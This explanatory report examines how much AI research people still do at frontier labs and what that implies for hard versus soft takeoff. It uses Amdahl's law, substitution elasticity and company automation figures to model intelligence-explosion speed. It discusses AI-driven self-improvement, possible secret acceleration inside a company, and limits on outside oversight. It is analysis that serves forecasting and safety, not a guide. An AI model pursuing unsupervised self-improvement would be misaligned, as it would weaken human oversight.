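# The human share of AI research and the speed of AI takeoff

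## What the human share of AI research means, and what hard and soft takeoff mean

AI developers use their models to help build the next ones. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to *Technical primer*, an introduction that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Better models can do more of the research that produces still better models, so the process may reinforce itself. How fast it does so depends partly on how much of the work people still do.

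AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI models, from choosing questions to running experiments and training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also includes the design and manufacture of chips where these improve AI. The narrower definition suits questions of speed better, because a new chip takes years to reach a data center, while new code can be used the same day.

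### One project, step by step

In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn mathematics from less text if someone first removed the worst third of the training data. Choosing that question over the forty others on their list takes judgement and almost no computing. So does designing the experiment, which means deciding how to score the text, how large a model to test on, and what result would count as failure.

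Then someone writes the code. This used to be a job for a person, and an AI agent can now do much of it, but the agent runs on chips, so handing the step over turns a need for people into a need for compute (the field's word for computing power). Running the experiment takes a great deal of compute and little thought, apart from watching for crashes. Interpreting the result takes thought again. The model trained on filtered text scores two points higher, and somebody has to work out whether that is the filter, or luck, or a filter that happened to keep text resembling the test. Last comes the decision whether the filter goes into the next big model. That step needs both, since a judgement made in a meeting commits compute on a scale far beyond the experiment's. A training run at the leading companies can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating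 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Toner and colleagues sort such tasks by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide who gets how much compute. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. The workshop report also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, with engineering the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In the filter project, AI first took over the steps between choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer. Humans still mostly do those two things, although AISI notes that in some projects AI systems already propose and test ideas.

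The project uses the same kind of chip for three purposes. *Experiment compute* tests research ideas, *training compute* produces the final model, and *inference compute* runs finished models, either to serve customers or to do research. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a company that wants to run a thousand more AI agents has to take chips from other work or buy more.

Inference compute can also be used to run AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how many. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI matches expert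 researchers, that it costs no more to run than today's models, and that no inference compute goes to paying customers. It also leaves out the chips those researchers would need for their experiments.

### Machines that design machines

Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

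Good's argument starts with a machine that already does everything, so the human share of the work is already zero. His definition leaves open how long each round of design takes, whether each round is harder than the one before, and what happens in the years when machines do half or nine-tenths of the design work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom identified a point within this transition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes it as "crossover", the point where most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. A good part of the present dispute is about the difference between AI providing most of those inputs and providing all of them.

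The modern version of Good's argument is about software alone. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI gets better when developers use more compute or improve the software. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the choice of data and the "scaffolding" (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in teams). Some software improvements let a model do the same work with less compute, and others let it do things no earlier model could.

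A *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion usually point to how long it takes to design chips and build factories, so Forethought, a research organisation, examines whether progress could accelerate without more chips. The stock would in fact keep growing, which makes acceleration more likely. Chan and colleagues also focus on software, because an improved model can be put to work on further research almost at once. They use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

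Companies and newspapers often call AI's contribution to AI research "recursive self-improvement", but the phrase has two senses, which differ in the human share of the work. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that some leading companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others apply it only to AI that does this fully autonomously. In the loose sense, it has gone on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. AISI uses the term only for a loop that needs no human intervention.

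### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. A *hard takeoff* takes months or less, while a *soft takeoff* takes years and passes through intermediate stages that people can see. When the rise begins is a separate question, called "timelines". CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines from takeoff speed, since a person can expect human-level AI very soon followed by a soft takeoff, or much later followed by a hard one.

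Many writers call a soft takeoff "slow" and a hard takeoff "fast", but they disagree about how long each lasts, so the labels convey little without a stated length of time. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Much of today's argument is about whether takeoff would last eight months or eight years, and both fall within Bostrom's moderate range. CeSIA counts a takeoff over "months or years" as slow and one over days or hours as fast.

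CeSIA also links speed to the shape of the curve. It associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with growth whose doubling time shrinks, for example from a year to a month to a week. Speed and shape usually go together, but not always. Capability that doubled every week would be growing exponentially, and the whole rise would still be over in months. Speed also doesn't determine continuity, since a fast takeoff can follow a smooth, predictable curve and a slow one can come in surprising jumps.

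In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, and a four-year doubling needs about 19 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research project AI Impacts, examined estimates of world output back to prehistory to see whether a faster takeoff would be unprecedented. He found two apparent precedents. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. These precedents are weak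 because records for those millennia are sparse.

The larger problem with the test is that it measures world output, which can grow at a different speed from the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* considers an economy with one part driven by AI and another driven by everything else. If the AI part starts small, its growth hardly affects the total until late. As an invented example, suppose AI-driven business makes up 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year and had not doubled before, so by Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew by the same factor every year.

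AI research could also speed up before the economy does. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether AI able to automate AI R&D would soon be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would. Others expected that biology or manufacturing would need their own data and slow trial and error, in which case the economy might not be transformed until months or years after AI research was. A large acceleration could even happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used elsewhere. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls world output overrated as a measure of both. It seems right to treat hard and soft takeoff as claims about what AI can do, and economic growth as a separate question.

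### Three ways to count the human part

The human share is the part of AI R&D work that people do. Its size can vary widely depending on whether one counts hours, money or tasks.

A hypothetical laboratory does 1,000 hours of research work in a week, with AI work measured by the hours it would take a skilled person. People do 400 of these hours and AI agents do 600, though the agents could do 950. People still do the 350 hours that agents could take over because nobody has set up the agents for that work yet, because the staff don't trust the results, or because they like the work. The laboratory pays its staff $200 an hour, or $80,000 for the week. It also spends $40,000 on inference compute for the agents and $280,000 on experiment compute.

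| What one counts | In this laboratory | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours: work that people do, out of all work done | 400 of 1,000 hours | 40% |
| Money: people's pay, out of all research spending | $80,000 of $400,000 | 20% |
| Tasks: work that only people can do, out of all work | 50 of 1,000 hours | 5% |

In economics, the *labour share* is the share of spending that goes to people. The *human-only share* is the share of tasks, weighted by working time, that only people can do. It equals 1 − α, where α is the share that AI can do.

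These numbers can also change independently. If the laboratory doubles its experiments and changes nothing else, the human share of spending falls from 20 to about 12 percent, even though the laboratory has automated nothing. If it has its agents do 1,000 more hours of routine testing that nobody would have paid a person to do, the human share of hours halves to 20 percent, but the same 50 hours of work still require a person. Those 50 hours matter most for speed because they limit how fast the research can go, however many agents the laboratory adds. They are also the hardest to observe, because timesheets don't distinguish the work that only people could have done from the rest of the work they did.

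The human share of spending also depends on whether experiments are included. In this laboratory it is a fifth when they are, and two-thirds when only the cost of people is compared with the cost of agents. Published figures also differ in what they count. Inc. Russia (2026), reporting on a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, gives two figures for OpenAI. The average researcher there directs nearly six working days' worth of agent work every day, which would put people at about a seventh of the hours. But at the prices outside customers pay, the agents cost only about twice as much as the researchers, so people account for a third of the combined bill, or more, since the pay figure omits stock. Anthropic's statement that its model Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development refers to work where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human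 supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times. The remaining 74 percent is therefore not the human share in any of the senses above.

### The central question

A shrinking human share of AI research could speed up progress gradually, or most of the gain could come only when AI takes over the last human step. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works so much more quickly than people. The acceleration would then show along the way, as in a soft takeoff. But writing code in a minute saves little time if the results then wait a week for someone to interpret them. Toner and colleagues describe a model of automation in which the tasks AI cannot do limit the overall pace of progress. Under that model, a laboratory could automate most of its work and still move at the speed of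 its people, then speed up suddenly when it automated the rest. According to the workshop report, evidence about the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation. Even if progress speeds up gradually as the human share shrinks, the takeoff would be hard if that share fell from half to nothing in a few months. It is also possible that every task AI takes over uncovers new work that only people can do, in which case AI would never take over the last human step.

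## How much of AI research people still do

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of AI's part in their own research in September 2026. Before that, outsiders mostly extrapolated whatever was easy to measure, such as the length of coding task that a model could finish, and guessed how much of a researcher's job it covered. O\*NET, the standard database of American jobs, is too coarse to show what that job consists of. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. So in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI lists more than sixty narrower tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results.

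Epoch AI also rated how much of each task current AI does, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale with the labels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews all of it |
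| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In the data-filter project described earlier, a human researcher comes up with the question at both AL3 and AL4. At AL3, the researcher also tells an agent how to score the text, checks its code, asks for a training run and assembles the results. At AL4, the researcher asks whether dropping the worst third of the data helps with mathematics, checks on the work occasionally, and approves the answer.

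### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a prototype R&D Automation Index based on the scale. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. That leaves about two-thirds at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely.

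The zero at AL5 is partly due to a demanding definition. Anthropic defines an AL5 system as one that finds the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a person. An agent that did everything alone after someone asked it to would not qualify.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records probably favour work that leaves text behind, and a researcher may spend an hour studying an odd result without writing anything. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The ratings depend a good deal on where a rater draws the line between "close direction" and "supervision",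 since about two-thirds of the work sits just below that line. The rise since February seems more trustworthy than the level, so long as Anthropic rated both months the same way.

The index doesn't give the human share of hours, which can't be calculated without knowing how much human time tasks at each level still take. Suppose that AL4 tasks take a tenth of the human time they used to, AL3 tasks two-fifths, and the rest four-fifths. People would then spend about 36 percent of the hours that the same work once took. If the fractions are a fifth, three-fifths and nine-tenths, the figure is 53 percent. These fractions are invented, but both sets are consistent with what Anthropic published.

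A company-wide percentage also needs weights, and the obvious weight for each kind of task is the staff time it takes. This works badly once staff change what they do. For example, a team might spend 60 hours a week on coding and 40 on choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI comes to lead all the coding, the team's score at AL4 is 60 percent. Suppose coding then needs only 10 hours of supervision, and the team spends the other 50 hours on experiments. Updating the weights from the new timesheets would lower the score to 10 percent, although AI does as much as before. Keeping the old weights would leave it at 60 percent, but they no longer match how the team spends its time, and they omit new tasks such as reading agents' logs. The index could therefore stay flat during rapid automation, and anyone comparing it across two years would need to know which weights the company used.

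A list of the tasks human researchers do may go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises key takeaways, which AI systems might never need to do if they can pass on results in other ways. Automating that task could then matter much less than the time researchers spend on it suggests.

### Who writes the code

The share of code that AI writes is the most widely quoted figure, and it makes the human part look smallest. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI generates half of new code, according to a figure from its parent company, Alphabet, cited in *Measuring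 AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes all of Google's programmers, most of whom don't do AI research.

Writing code is one step in research, and was among the easiest to hand over to AI. A researcher who no longer writes code may spend the day deciding what the agents should build and checking what they built. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, so researchers now spend at least some of their former coding time on review.

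AI's share of the code can go from almost nothing to 80 percent without people writing any less, if total output grows enough. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers almost certainly don't type more code than they used to, because the remaining 20 percent includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that Anthropic failed to attribute. One employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

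Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Those four years count towards AI's share of the work, but the fixes didn't save anyone four years, because no one was going to make them.

### OpenAI's research intern

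According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that the company expected AI to be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

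This describes what the system can do, not how much of the research it does. A company with such an intern could use it for a twentieth of its research or for half. An intern that handles "well-defined" tasks also leaves people a lot to do, since turning a vague suspicion into such a task is a large part of what researchers do. People at OpenAI also still choose the priorities and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

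OpenAI's usage figures come closer to measuring the human share of research. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. By this count, people did 24 percent of the hours, compared with about a seventh based on the figures in the AISI letter.

OpenAI's ratio doesn't determine people's share of the work, because an agent can get more or less done in an hour than a skilled person. In one case at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. If OpenAI's agents always worked at that rate, 3.1 agent-workdays would equal 25 to 37 days of human work, and people's share would be 3 or 4 percent. If the agents instead worked at human speed and spent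 half their time on failed attempts, people's share would be 39 percent.

Counts of agents are even harder to compare between companies. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. Over 24 hours, that would amount to 90,000 eight-hour workdays. Even if Anthropic had a research staff of 5,000, this would be 18 agent-workdays per person each day, about six times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic may use more agents, but the two companies may also differ in what they count as an agent at work.

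How often people step in is a more informative measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Over the six months before its report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by an AI model, where success meant finishing without needing correction. This looks better than OpenAI's result, but the two measure different things. OpenAI looked only at successes and counted any intervention, while Anthropic looked at all sessions and sorted them by how open-ended the task was, not by how long it would take a person. The OpenAI result is perhaps more useful for estimating the human share, because it shows that a task can count as a success for AI and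 still need human help.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026 and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the tokens. Agents may do almost none of the planning, but token counts are poor evidence for this because decisions take few tokens to write. An agent could write 200,000 tokens of code for one experiment and use only twenty tokens to choose the next.

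Some human work has disappeared without anyone formally handing it over. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and there was no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. A survey of how researchers spend their own time could easily miss this, because much of the time was saved by the colleagues who used to answer.

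### Pay and computing power

OpenAI's report also allows a rough estimate of the dollar value of the inference its research staff use. Half of the people in the research organisation use more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a tenth use more than $7,000. Counting the top tenth at $7,000, the next four-tenths at $600 and the lower half at zero gives an average of at least $940 a day, or $235,000 per person over 250 working days. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since this assumes that the lower half use nothing.

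The AISI letter's estimate that the agents cost about twice as much as the researchers also uses list prices. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, so the agents may cost it less and the human share may be higher. But a chip running an agent can't serve a paying customer, so when all of OpenAI's chips are in use, the list price roughly reflects the revenue it gives up.

Neither calculation includes experiments. Counting them cut the human share from two-thirds to a fifth in the imaginary laboratory described earlier. Chan and colleagues propose that companies publish the "capital share", or spending on compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. If all other spending went on pay, the human share of spending would be 100 percent minus this figure. They consider the capital share fairly easy to calculate, but companies do not yet do so routinely.

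A rising capital share wouldn't prove that research is being automated, though. A company that buys twice as many chips for experiments raises its capital share even if its staff do the same work as before, and OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. It would help to know what the chips are used for. Agents are probably taking on more of the work if a growing part of research compute goes to running the company's own models, but they may not be if it goes to bigger experiments.

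### What companies keep to themselves

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to release. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas that came from AI. The missing information about ideas matters most for the human share, because if people still supply the ideas behind most of the gains, AI has mostly taken over execution. Sarma and colleagues also note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

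METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR judged that the company develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, and it is likely to grow stronger as AI does more of the research, so voluntary disclosure may get worse as outsiders come to need it more.

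Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, some of which would get around this problem. Companies could report the sensitive ones confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. To measure hours, Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an agent's output. If time moved from the research itself to directing and checking agents, this would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may not like being watched.

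The number of researchers is much easier to collect, and partly visible on LinkedIn, but it could be badly misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable as AI does more of the work around them. A company might then keep hiring more researchers until it needs none, so a growing staff is weak evidence that people still do most of the work.

Two of the proposals concern decisions, for which hours worked are a poor measure. Companies could survey the people responsible for large commitments, such as starting a training run or dividing compute between teams, and ask whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted mostly unchanged. Respondents might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Companies could also keep a list of the actions that AI may take without human approval. This would show where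 policy requires people, but not whether AI could do the work without them. For example, a laboratory might require human approval for every big training run long after that approval had stopped improving the decision.

### Which human share each figure measures

| Figure | What it counts | Nearest sense of "human share" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, and none is autonomous | Work, sorted by the part AI plays in it | Tasks, but by who does them now, not by who could |
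| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Lines of code | None of the three |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Running time against working time | Hours: about 24% human, if an agent's hour equals a person's |
| Agents cost about twice as much as OpenAI's researchers | Inference at list prices against pay | Money, without experiments: about a third human |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Ability to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Human-only share, but with no percentage |

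The human-only share, which limits the speed of research, is the one share that nobody has measured. Anthropic's index can't supply it, partly because the answer depends on how finely the work is divided. If a task counts as automatable only when AI can do all of it, from spotting the problem to deploying the solution, the zero at AL5 is consistent with a human-only share of 100 percent. If every small step counts separately, a task at AL4 may need a person for only a few minutes of supervision, and the share could be far lower. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly take over at very different times. That rule is sensible, but it requires a forecast of what AI will take over, which is the question at issue. The clearest qualitative evidence is METR's conclusion, in McCandlish's summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on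 its own.

One experiment that Chan and colleagues propose could estimate the human-only share of AI research, meaning the share of working time spent on tasks that still need a person. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI alone, to people alone, and to people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the mixed team on a task, that task would no longer need a person. If such tasks made up 80 percent of working time, the human-only share would be 20 percent. The experiment would take skilled researchers away from their jobs, and the result would depend on which tasks the organisers picked. Mixed teams have the advantage on long, ambiguous problems, and AI alone has it on well-defined ones, which are much easier to put into an experiment.

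## How much faster research gets when part of it is automated

If people still have to do 20 percent of the work, research can go at most five times as fast as before, however quickly AI does the other 80 percent. This reasoning comes from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI and treats the novel part of a task as the part that doesn't speed up.

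### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do a share α of the work s times as fast as they can. People still need 100 × (1 − α) hours for the rest, and the AI needs 100 × α/s hours. Dividing the old 100 hours by the new total gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

If AI does half the work of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Infinitely fast AI would save only 5 more hours.

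| Share that AI can do (α) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The AI's speed hardly matters when 50 percent of the research is automated, but it matters a great deal at 99 percent, because people then need only one hour and the AI's own working time makes up most of the rest.

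A steady fall in the human-only share can therefore produce a late jump in speed. Suppose that share starts at 100 percent and falls by ten percentage points every six months, and that AI works 100 times as fast as people. Research would run at twice its old speed after two and a half years and at about nine times after four and a half. Six months later, when AI took over the last tenth, research would run at 100 times its old speed. If AI were only ten times as fast as people, the same last step would raise the speed from 5.3 to 10 times, which is less than a doubling. If the human-only share instead halved every six months, the limit it sets on speed would double each time.

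The speedup s has to account for the time people spend checking the AI's work. If AI does an hour's work in one minute and a person then reviews it for ten, the task takes 11 minutes, so s is about 5.5. A faster model could raise s to at most 6, because the review would still take ten minutes.

### When tasks can partly replace one another

Amdahl's law assumes that people whose work AI takes over move on to the work that remains. A researcher working alone does this anyway, because they do every step themselves. This may be harder in a laboratory. If half the staff can only write code, automating the coding leaves the other half with as much work as before, and the research goes no faster.

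Amdahl's law also assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but a real laboratory would change the mix. Once writing code takes almost no work, a team that used to spend a week deciding which of ten data filters to test might test all ten, if it has enough chips. Gustafson's law describes a similar case in computing, where people with more processors can take on bigger problems, not just finish the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents it as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law.

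In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If coding gets 1 percent cheaper relative to other research tasks, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will do about σ percent more coding relative to those tasks. At σ = 0 the mix never changes, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 or above, enough coding could make up for any shortage of other work. Between 0 and 1, the other tasks still limit how much research speeds up, but the limit is higher than under Amdahl's law.

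Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this limit from a model in which L human researchers have unlimited AI labour for the tasks that AI can do:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The ceiling on research output, as a multiple of what people would produce alone, is the product of two factors. People move from the automated tasks to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as many people as before, which is Amdahl's limit. Abundant automated work also partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, which multiplies the result by (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0 this second factor is 1, so the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks gives a ceiling of 2 × 3, or about 6 times the research of people alone. Automating 90 percent gives 10 × 37, or about 370 times.

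| σ | Ceiling with 50% automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 367 |
| 0.67 | 8.2 | about 1,070 |
| 0.83 | 59 | about 760,000 |

Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli took 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and allowed a range from 0 to 0.83. Two other models of AI and growth use 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily machines replace workers in whole economies, which are weak evidence about whether more code can replace a better choice of experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses σ for a different quantity, the substitution between research labour and the compute for experiments. Because σ for research tasks is so uncertain, the ceiling on the speedup at 90 percent automation could be anywhere from 10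 times to several hundred thousand times, and the formula is more useful for showing what the speedup depends on than for predicting it.

Uncertainty about σ also makes it harder to infer from a measured speed-up how much research has been automated. With plenty of AI labour, a laboratory that has doubled its speed has automated half its tasks if σ is 0, but only about a quarter if σ is 0.61.

### When AI labour is limited

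A company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run. Tadepalli measures their combined labour, X, by the number of human researchers it is worth. If a laboratory has 100 people, X is 900, and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the AI labour covers those tasks and the people cover the rest, so every task gets the same amount of labour. Research then runs ten times as fast as it would with the people alone, which is the most that 1,000 researchers' worth of labour can achieve in this model.

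Now suppose AI learns to do 95 percent. It can take on the new tasks only by neglecting some of the old ones, and people drift back to automated work to fill the gaps. Nothing gets faster. In general, automating more tasks stops helping once α reaches X/(L + X), here 900 out of 1,000. Beyond that point, only more AI labour helps. It can come from more chips or from AI that does its existing tasks better or more cheaply, since Tadepalli counts both of those as gains in efficiency. (Acceleration that sustains itself needs AI to improve in both range and efficiency.)

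The next table gives the speed of research at σ = 0.61, compared with people working alone.

| Share that AI can do (α) | AI labour worth 9 times the staff | 99 times the staff | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 32 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | about 134,000 |

In the first column, most of the gain comes by the time 80 percent of tasks are automated, and automating the last tenth adds nothing. Research speed jumps late only if a large supply of AI labour is ready when the last tasks are automated.

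It is hard to tell how much agent labor is available. OpenAI's ratio in August was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If an agent's hour were worth a person's and the company had no more agents to call on, research would be 4.1 times as fast once 76 percent of tasks were automated, and automating more would not speed it up further. But Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of 20 million potential AI researchers would put that threshold above 99.9 percent, even with a human staff of 5,000. The share of tasks that only humans can do would then limit the speed of research until almost all tasks were automated.

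### Why human work can gain in value

People's share of research tasks can fall while their share of the value of research rises. Their share of the value is the fraction of the budget they would receive if every hour of labour, human or AI, were paid what it added to the result.

Suppose again that a laboratory has 100 people and AI labour worth another 100, with half the tasks automated. People then account for half the value. Later, the AI labour is worth 9,900 researchers and AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, people now do only 20 percent of the tasks but account for 66 percent of the value. The laboratory has so much code that another hour of coding adds little, but more time spent choosing experiments helps put that code to use.

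This is the *Baumol effect*. The economist William Baumol used it to explain why live music gets more expensive as factories become more productive. It requires tasks to be complements, meaning that σ is below 1. If tasks could easily replace one another, the laboratory would do more of the automated ones.

This rise in value may not last. If AI labour stays at 9,900 and AI learns to do 90 percent of the tasks, people's share of the value falls to 34 percent, and to 1 percent if AI learns to do 99 percent. Researchers' pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before companies have little need for them, so high salaries would be poor evidence that full automation is far away.

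### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

The best-known argument about these limits concerns AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much AI would speed up software research at four milestones. One milestone is the superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has researchers. The last column below uses Amdahl's law to show the most hours of a 40-hour week that could go without any speedup at each milestone, assuming everything else took no time.

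| Milestone | Speed-up | Work that could stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1 minute |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone, with no growth in training compute, would need more than a century to get from the first milestone to the last. With these speed-ups, their median forecast was about one year.

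*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a response from April 2025, calls a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection" because it leaves no room for even a small task that AI does badly. Building a model includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and new kinds of work keep appearing as models get more complex. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. According to the post, engineers often start to run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

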